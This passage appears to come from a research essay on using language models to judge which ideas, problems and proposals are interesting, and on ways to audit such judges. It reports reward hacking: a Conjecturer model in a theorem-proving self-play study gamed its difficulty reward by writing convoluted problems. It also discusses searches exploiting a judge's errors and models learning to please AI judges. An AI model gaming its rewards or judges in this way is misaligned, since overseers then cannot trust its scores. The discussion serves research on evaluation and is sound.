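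This reply doesn't cover what Jiang and colleagues found about judges. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and language models. The scores agreed less with the human averages among answers of similar quality and among answers that people disagreed about.

Simple statistics explains part of the first result. If a judge's errors vary as much as the answers' quality does, its scores correlate with quality at 0.71. Among answers whose quality has only a quarter of the original variance, the same errors lower the correlation to 0.45. Close calls are harder for any judge, and Jiang and colleagues' result doesn't prove that models are especially bad at them. The practical problem is the same either way, because a competent search, like the one that produced the machine-written contest problems, leaves mostly close calls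 for its judge.

### Self-preference

Many systems, such as The AI Scientist, use the same model to generate and judge ideas, so any bias the model has towards its own output will affect which ideas the system keeps.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met about two thirds of the grading criteria. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard.

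If a model preferred its own version of a task to a better one written by a person, a system that kept whichever version the model preferred would discard the better one. Running the system for longer wouldn't help, because the same preference would decide every round.

A developer can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different company, as OMNI-EPIC did when GPT-4o assessed tasks written by Claude 3 Opus. This should remove a model's preference for its own work, but not a preference that many models share. A model might also learn to please AI judges in general. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports this as an impression of GPT-6.2 Astra, not a measurement.

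### Drift in self-set problems

A learned judge can also prevent this kind of failure. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, wanted a language model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, many of them too hard for it at first. One copy of the model, the Conjecturer, writes an easier practice problem for each unsolved theorem. A second copy, the Solver, makes eight attempts at each problem, and Lean checks the proofs. A third copy, the Guide, scores the practice problem for its relevance to the theorem and its clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is

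$$R = (1 - s) \times g,$$

where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $g$ is the Guide's score. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent. A problem that the Solver proves in two of its eight attempts earns 0.75 if the Guide gives it 1, but only 0.15 if the Guide gives it 0.2.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer's reward rose with the difficulty of a problem, as long as the problem was still solvable. It learned to get this reward by writing convoluted problems. Late in training, nearly all of them ended in a string of alternatives ("this or that or the other"), compared with fewer than 10 percent of the target theorems, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. The Solver had more problems to practise on but proved fewer of the target theorems.

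The Guide kept the practice problems similar in form to the targets. Bailey and colleagues project that the system would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. They are cautious about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point benefit is probably real but small. Trained with this method, the 7-billion-weight model came to prove more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights could prove in four attempts at each.

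This is good evidence for Zhang and colleagues' position, because a formula failed under long optimisation and a language model's judgement corrected it. The Guide's average score was high throughout and the problems remained sensible, so the Conjecturer does not seem to have learned to get high scores for bad problems.

But the Guide was partly applying objections that people had already made. Bailey and colleagues had first done a long trial run, looked for flaws in the problems, and rewritten the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The target theorems mattered even more. They kept the practice problems relevant, and an open-ended search has no such list. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the targets from the Conjecturer's instructions, the practice problems did not help at all.

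### Entrenchment of past taste

Bailey and colleagues never updated the Guide during training, and they doubt that a fixed Guide would be enough for the hardest theorems, because the problems that help the Solver will change as it improves. What people find interesting also changes, and some ideas are valuable because they change it. A judge trained on the mathematics of 1870 would have had little reason to favour Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets. Leopold Kronecker, a leading mathematician of the time, opposed the theory, but it later became the usual foundation of mathematics.

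The case for this danger rests more on argument than on measurement. Suppose 20 percent of a field's projects are unconventional, and a judge approves them half as often as the others. If researchers then propose new projects in the same proportions as the approved ones, the unconventional share falls to 11 percent after one round, 6 percent after two and less than 1 percent after five. Meanwhile, a new judge trained on the latest projects would match the field's choices more and more closely, because an increasing share of those choices would be the previous judge's.

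Human referees also reject work that is ahead of its time, as Polanyi found when other chemists dismissed his theory of gases. A referee may hold the same opinions for decades, but a developer can retrain a model every few months. Tong and colleagues' judge did about as well on papers from 2025 as on older ones, which suggests that what gets cited doesn't change very fast.

Referees differ from one another. If each of five referees has an independent 20 percent chance of accepting an unusual paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is 67 percent. If all five rely on the same model, the chance may be only 20 percent. Retraining the model doesn't solve this, particularly if the new training data is work that the old model approved.

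People might also adopt the judge's taste, and then even fresh human ratings would not reveal the problem. Jiang and colleagues worry about this, and found that 15 percent of the open-ended requests in their collection asked a chatbot to brainstorm or suggest ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues list several studies arguing that language models make people's creative work more alike, but they think the published evidence is too weak to establish a "hivemind".

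### Control and creativity

The usual way to prevent overoptimisation is to keep a system's output close to ordinary items, where the judge is reliable. In Aouad and colleagues' terms, this means keeping $K$ small. The restriction does little harm to a chatbot, because most users want fairly ordinary answers. But an open-ended search is supposed to find things unlike anything that came before, so the restriction would defeat much of its purpose.

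In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) saw this as a safety problem and asked whether the creativity of open-ended systems, including those that might one day design other AI systems, can be "productively and predictably controlled". *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that such systems trade control for creativity. Since they have no fixed objective, guidance that works at one stage may fail later, so people have to keep updating it.

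Gao and colleagues calculated how much retraining the judge might help. Suppose a system moves the same total distance from ordinary answers in $k$ equal steps, and people supply new preferences to retrain the judge before each step. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the final quality rises by an amount proportional to $\ln k$, so going from one step to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail once the steps become very small. Every step also needs people to judge the newest and strangest items, which they have the least experience of judging.

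## How to check a model's judgements of interest

The scores a judge gives keep rising even while a search exploits its errors, so the user needs other evidence that the judge still works. Checks range from a few minutes of computing to thousands of hours of research. The quicker checks can expose a bad judge but are poor at confirming that a judge is good.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

The easiest check needs no human ratings. A tester shows the model two ideas in both orders, rewords an idea without changing its content, or removes the authors' names, and sees whether its judgement changes.

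Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of ideas in both orders and chooses the same idea both times in 700 of them. In each of the other 300 pairs it must be right once and wrong once, so its average accuracy can't exceed 85 percent. The tester can work this out without knowing which ideas are better.

A judge can pass this check and still be useless. A judge that always chose the longer proposal would pick the same idea regardless of order or names.

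Wording can mislead human reviewers too. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used a language model to rewrite human and machine research proposals in a single style before experts rated them. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten proposals apart. But the machine's proposals averaged almost 1,200 words and the human ones about 900, so length may still have influenced the ratings.

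### Agreement with people

The usual check compares the model's ratings with people's, using the agreement between two groups of people as a noise ceiling. This ceiling is an estimate; Mishra and colleagues put theirs at 0.72, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

For research proposals, the ceiling can be very low. In Si and colleagues' study, 79 experts in language processing wrote 298 reviews, with two to four reviewers for each proposal. The researchers randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of proposals, and checked whether the other half agreed on which proposals belonged in each. The halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0 and 71.9 percent for papers at two machine-learning conferences, where the reviewers could see results.

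Si and colleagues also tested five model judges against the reviewers' average scores. The best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare proposals in pairs, was right 53.3 percent of the time. The worst, the reviewer from an early version of The AI Scientist, was right 43.3 percent of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test on 60 proposals, with 32 right for the best judge and 26 for the worst, so none of the judges was clearly different from guessing. The results gave no good reason to rely on these judges, but the test was too small to show that they were worse than a single human reviewer.

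The best judge had done much better in an earlier test. Given pairs of conference papers rewritten as proposals, one accepted and one rejected, it picked the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time. It may have remembered some of the papers, which were already public, or the papers may have differed more in quality than the new ideas did. Either way, its accuracy on papers was a poor guide to its accuracy on new ideas.

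A correlation or an accuracy score doesn't settle whether a judge can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining people, and how well the person left out does.
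2. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge agrees with them at least as well as the person does, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person agrees at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Do the same for every other person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

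Suppose the judge is closer to the others on 15 of 100 ideas, the expert left out is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho^f = 0.80$ and $\rho^h = 0.85$. Calderon and colleagues allow a difference of 0.2 for experts, whose time is expensive, and the judge wins with that allowance (p < 0.01). It would not win with the 0.1 they allow for crowd workers (p ≈ 0.2). So a judge can pass even though it agrees with the experts slightly less than they agree with one another.

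They tried six models on ten sets of human ratings. On nine sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. That task is arguably one of the closest of the ten to a judgement of interest. Success also depended on the quality being rated. When the models rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities.

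Calderon and colleagues' test works best when the same people rate every item, which is rarely practical for research ideas because no expert can review hundreds. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the overall agreement changes. By default, a judge passes if disagreement rises by at most 10 percent, so an agreement of 0.40 could fall no lower than 0.34. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 sets of ratings, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. Some of that increase may come from choosing the best of several prompts on the same data.

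Both tests work badly where people hardly agree. Omar and colleagues recommend theirs only if human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2. The 56.1 percent agreement among Si and colleagues' reviewers corresponds to roughly 0.12, so their proposals would probably not qualify.

A less obvious problem arises when people do agree. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority's verdict or the average rating, so it would get a perfect score while rejecting every idea that only a minority loves. Both papers offer variants that give minority views more weight. Si and colleagues add that a model may rely on superficial cues to agree with people more consistently than people agree with each other.

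### Planted dull items

A tester can also take items that people have singled out as interesting, write dull versions of them, and check whether the model ranks the originals higher. A dull version of a theorem might be a special case, or the same theorem with a pointless condition added. A dull version of a research idea could be a disguised copy of a published method, like those that Gupta and Pruthi found. If each original competes with four dull versions, guessing ranks it first 20 percent of the time. With 100 originals, a score above about 28 percent would be unlikely to come from guessing.

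This check shows which kinds of dullness the judge fails to detect, which an overall agreement score does not. It covers only the kinds the tester thought of. In Crafter, agents guided by Zhang and colleagues' language model did almost as well as agents guided by the oracle, but a long search may find tasks that are dull in ways other than the planted repeats.

The dull versions may also share a style that the judge can recognise, and part of the small advantage of Gangloff's formula on variants came from such a style. A tester can guard against this by having several people write the dull versions and by withholding at least one kind of variant from the judge's developers.

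A developer could keep checking a system while it is running by planting a few known duds in every batch of ideas. Similarly, airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners a fake image of a weapon to check that they are paying attention. The same kind of check works on human raters. Mishra and colleagues excluded participants who rated "What is 28 + 13?" above 90 out of 100 for interest.

### Choices made after training

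A model may rate a result highly only because it learned in training that the result is famous. Testing the model on choices people made after its training data end reduces this risk. Gangloff tested his formula similarly, by fitting it to lists of notable theorems as they stood on past dates. It typically ranked the theorems that curators later added at about the 88th percentile.

Testing a language model requires new items as well as new choices. Most of the theorems that curators added were already standard results, so textbooks in the model's training data could have covered them years before they were listed. New papers are a better test, but the tester has to wait for other people to respond to them, and early responses partly reflect fashion.

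As more people consult models before they decide, a tester will also need a record of choices that people made without a model's help.

### Auditing a random sample

Someone who uses a model to judge interest mostly needs to know how well it judges the items their own system produces. They can test this directly by having people rate a random sample of those items and comparing the ratings with the model's.

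Suppose a system produces 10,000 ideas and the judge calls 30 percent of them interesting. Experts then rate a random 400 without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge also calls 30 percent of this sample interesting, but the experts call only 18 percent interesting. These percentages don't show how often the judge and the experts chose the same ideas, so suppose the sample divides as follows.

| | Experts: interesting | Experts: dull | Total |
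|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: interesting | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Judge: dull | 12 | 268 | 280 |
| Total | 72 | 328 | 400 |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how to combine a few human ratings with many predictions by a model. The method takes the judge's figure for the ideas that nobody rated and subtracts the judge's average error in the sample. Let $f$ be 1 if the judge calls an idea interesting and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the experts' verdict in the same form. With $n = 400$ rated ideas and $N = 9{,}600$ others (marked with a tilde), the estimate is

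$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big) = 0.30 - 0.12 = 0.18.$$

Its uncertainty depends on how much the judge's errors vary. The difference $f - Y$ is 1 for 60 ideas, −1 for 12 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $72/400 - 0.12^2 = 0.1656$. The variance of $f$ is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The 95 percent interval is then

$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1656}{400} + \frac{0.21}{9600}} \approx 0.18 \pm 0.041,$$

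or 13.9 to 22.1 percent.

The experts' 400 ratings alone would give 18 percent with a margin of only 3.8 points, so including the judge has made the estimate less precise. This happens when a judge makes so many errors that correcting for them adds more noise than its opinions remove. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$ that depends on how useful it is:

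$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

With a weight of 0, the judge's ratings have no effect on the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Here the covariance is $60/400 - 0.18 \times 0.30 = 0.096$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.44. The estimate is still 18 percent, but the margin of error shrinks to 3.2 percentage points. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 560 expert ratings, so the judge's 10,000 ratings improve precision as much as about 160 more expert ratings would.

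Without correction, the judge's 10,000 verdicts would give an estimate of 30 percent with a margin of only 0.9 points, which is precise but far too high. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares corrected and uncorrected intervals for estimates of how often one model's answers beat another's. When the judge was badly biased, the uncorrected intervals never contained the right value, while those from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should.

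When choosing the 400 ideas, it also helps to decide how many human ratings to collect for each kind of verdict by the judge, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. In this example, the experts agree with the judge on nearly all the ideas it calls dull but on only half of those it calls interesting. Taking half the sample, instead of 30 percent, from the ideas it calls interesting and reweighting the results would reduce the margin to about 2.9 points.

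The same table shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Of the 3,000 ideas it would accept, about 1,500 would interest the experts. It would also reject about 300 ideas that would interest them, though the sample contains only 12 such cases, so the true number could be from about 130 to 470. An audit of only the accepted ideas would not find these mistaken rejections.

The correction applies only to ideas like those the experts sampled. If the system then optimises for the judge's approval, the share that the judge rates as interesting might rise to 60 percent. Subtracting the old error of 12 points would suggest that the experts like 48 percent, when a new sample might show that they still like only 18 percent. The audit therefore has to be repeated regularly. With 400 ratings each time, two audits can reliably distinguish 18 percent from 26 percent but not from 21 percent, so a slow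 decline may take several audits to detect.

Random samples also tend to miss rare but serious errors, such as a worthless idea that gets the judge's top score. Auditors should also read the judge's highest-scoring ideas, but leave these extra readings out of the estimate.

### Carrying the ideas out

Experts who rate a proposal are still guessing how it would turn out. The most informative check is to carry it out, as Si and colleagues did in two studies of ideas for prompting language models.

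In the first study, 49 researchers each had ten days to write a proposal on a topic such as safety or factual accuracy. For each proposal, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them with the pairwise judge. One of the researchers running the study chose 49 proposals from the system's output by hand. Only 17 of these were also among the judge's choices.

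The expert reviewers did not know where the proposals came from. They gave the machine proposals chosen by the judge an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human proposals 4.84, a significant difference. Machine proposals picked by hand averaged 5.81. The reviewers also found the machine proposals more exciting, but scored them about the same overall as the human proposals unless a person had picked them.

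The human writers had probably not submitted their best ideas. Most had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one of these ideas within their preferred topics. The machine had proposed 24 of the assigned ideas and people had proposed 19. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They each worked for 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code, again without knowing whether a person or the machine had proposed the idea.

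| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Machine's ideas, before | Machine's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine's ideas fell significantly more than people's ideas on all four scores. People's ideas then scored higher on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each project was treated as a single data point. The study therefore shows that the experts had overrated the machine's ideas, but it doesn't show that people's ideas were better.

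Effectiveness scores were bound to change once there were results to look at. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the methods were the same as before. Perhaps the machine's proposals had only sounded new. Other researchers might have published similar work in the meantime, but that should also have lowered the novelty score of people's ideas, which hardly moved.

The researchers made about three changes per project, whether the idea came from a person or the machine. For six of the machine's ideas, they dropped a planned evaluation by human raters because it would have cost too much. One reviewer had called one such plan, which would have had native speakers of several languages judge the output, a possible major contribution. But removing all six ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions. A more important reason seems to be that the first reviewers often assumed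 the experiments would succeed. The later reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Scores before and after were almost unrelated. For excitement, the correlation was 0.21 among people's ideas and −0.32 among the machine's. With so few projects, neither differs clearly from zero, and these reviewers agreed so little that the correlation would be weak even if the quality of each idea never changed. Still, a judge that perfectly predicted the first ratings would have been almost no help in finding the projects that did well.

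The 43 projects in this check took about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. This kind of check is becoming much less work for people in fields where agents can do the experiments, as they did for Kanke.

A project's success is also an imperfect measure of its interest. The effectiveness score measures whether a method beat existing ones, but a surprising failure can be more interesting than a small improvement. The final scores still came from reviewers, who had better evidence than before but could be wrong.

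### Putting the results to use

Human ratings from an audit can improve the judge as well as test it. Zhang and colleagues propose "open-endedness with human feedback", which adapts a method developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. People would say which of the search's discoveries interest them, and the developers would retrain the judge on their answers. As the search produced unfamiliar kinds of discoveries, the judge would keep receiving examples of them, instead of relying on what people had written before the search began.

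However, the developer can't use the same ratings both to train the judge and to audit it. A judge trained on the 400 audited ideas will agree with the experts more about those ideas than about others, so its measured error will be too small. The developer could train on 300 of the ratings and keep 100 for the audit, but the margin of error would roughly double. People also need to rate some of the ideas the judge rejected, or retraining will never correct its mistaken rejections.

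A formula can provide another check between audits. It can measure how many earlier results a proof relies on or how fast a learner is improving, and neither is affected by the fluent writing and bold claims that may impress a language model. But a language model can recognise that a theorem with an enormous proof is only a curiosity. Gangloff found that formulas and language models capture partly different things, so cases where they disagree sharply are good ones to send to a person.

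Requiring both the formula and the judge to approve an idea would remove a lot of dull ideas. In the audit example, the experts would find 8,200 of the 10,000 ideas dull. If the formula and the judge each passed 5 percent of these by mistake, and their mistakes were independent, about 410 would get past either one alone but only about 20 would get past both. Requiring both approvals would also reject more good ideas. If each independently approved 80 percent of the 1,800 good ideas, about 650 would fail at least one check.

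In practice, the formula's mistakes and the language model's won't be fully independent. A formula fitted to theorems that the model has read about may share some of its preferences. A search rewarded only when both rate an idea as interesting will also be steered towards ideas that both overrate. If the formula's score is used only as a check and never as a reward, growing disagreement between the formula and the model is an early warning that the search has begun to exploit the model's errors.

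### Value that takes years to show

All these checks rely on human opinion at some point, and people can be wrong for a long time. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and hardly anyone paid attention to them until 1900. If a model had judged the paper to be a minor study of plant hybrids during those years, a panel of botanists would probably have agreed. A test against people's later choices would also have supported that judgement, unless the tester had waited until 1900.

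Correcting a judge with human ratings doesn't remove this kind of error. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which describes a way to reduce judges' biases, acknowledges that the corrected judge inherits the limitations of the human ratings behind it. The audit's margin of 3.2 points covers only variation between random samples, not the possibility that the experts were wrong about many of the ideas. Asking more experts with the same training would shrink the margin without making the experts any less wrong.

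Carrying out an idea gives better evidence sooner, but a few months of work can't show what a result will make possible decades later. Definitions present the same problem on a small scale, since Gangloff found that their value shows mainly in their later use. A developer can at least keep the rejected ideas and the judge's reasons for rejecting them, so that people can reconsider them when they know more.
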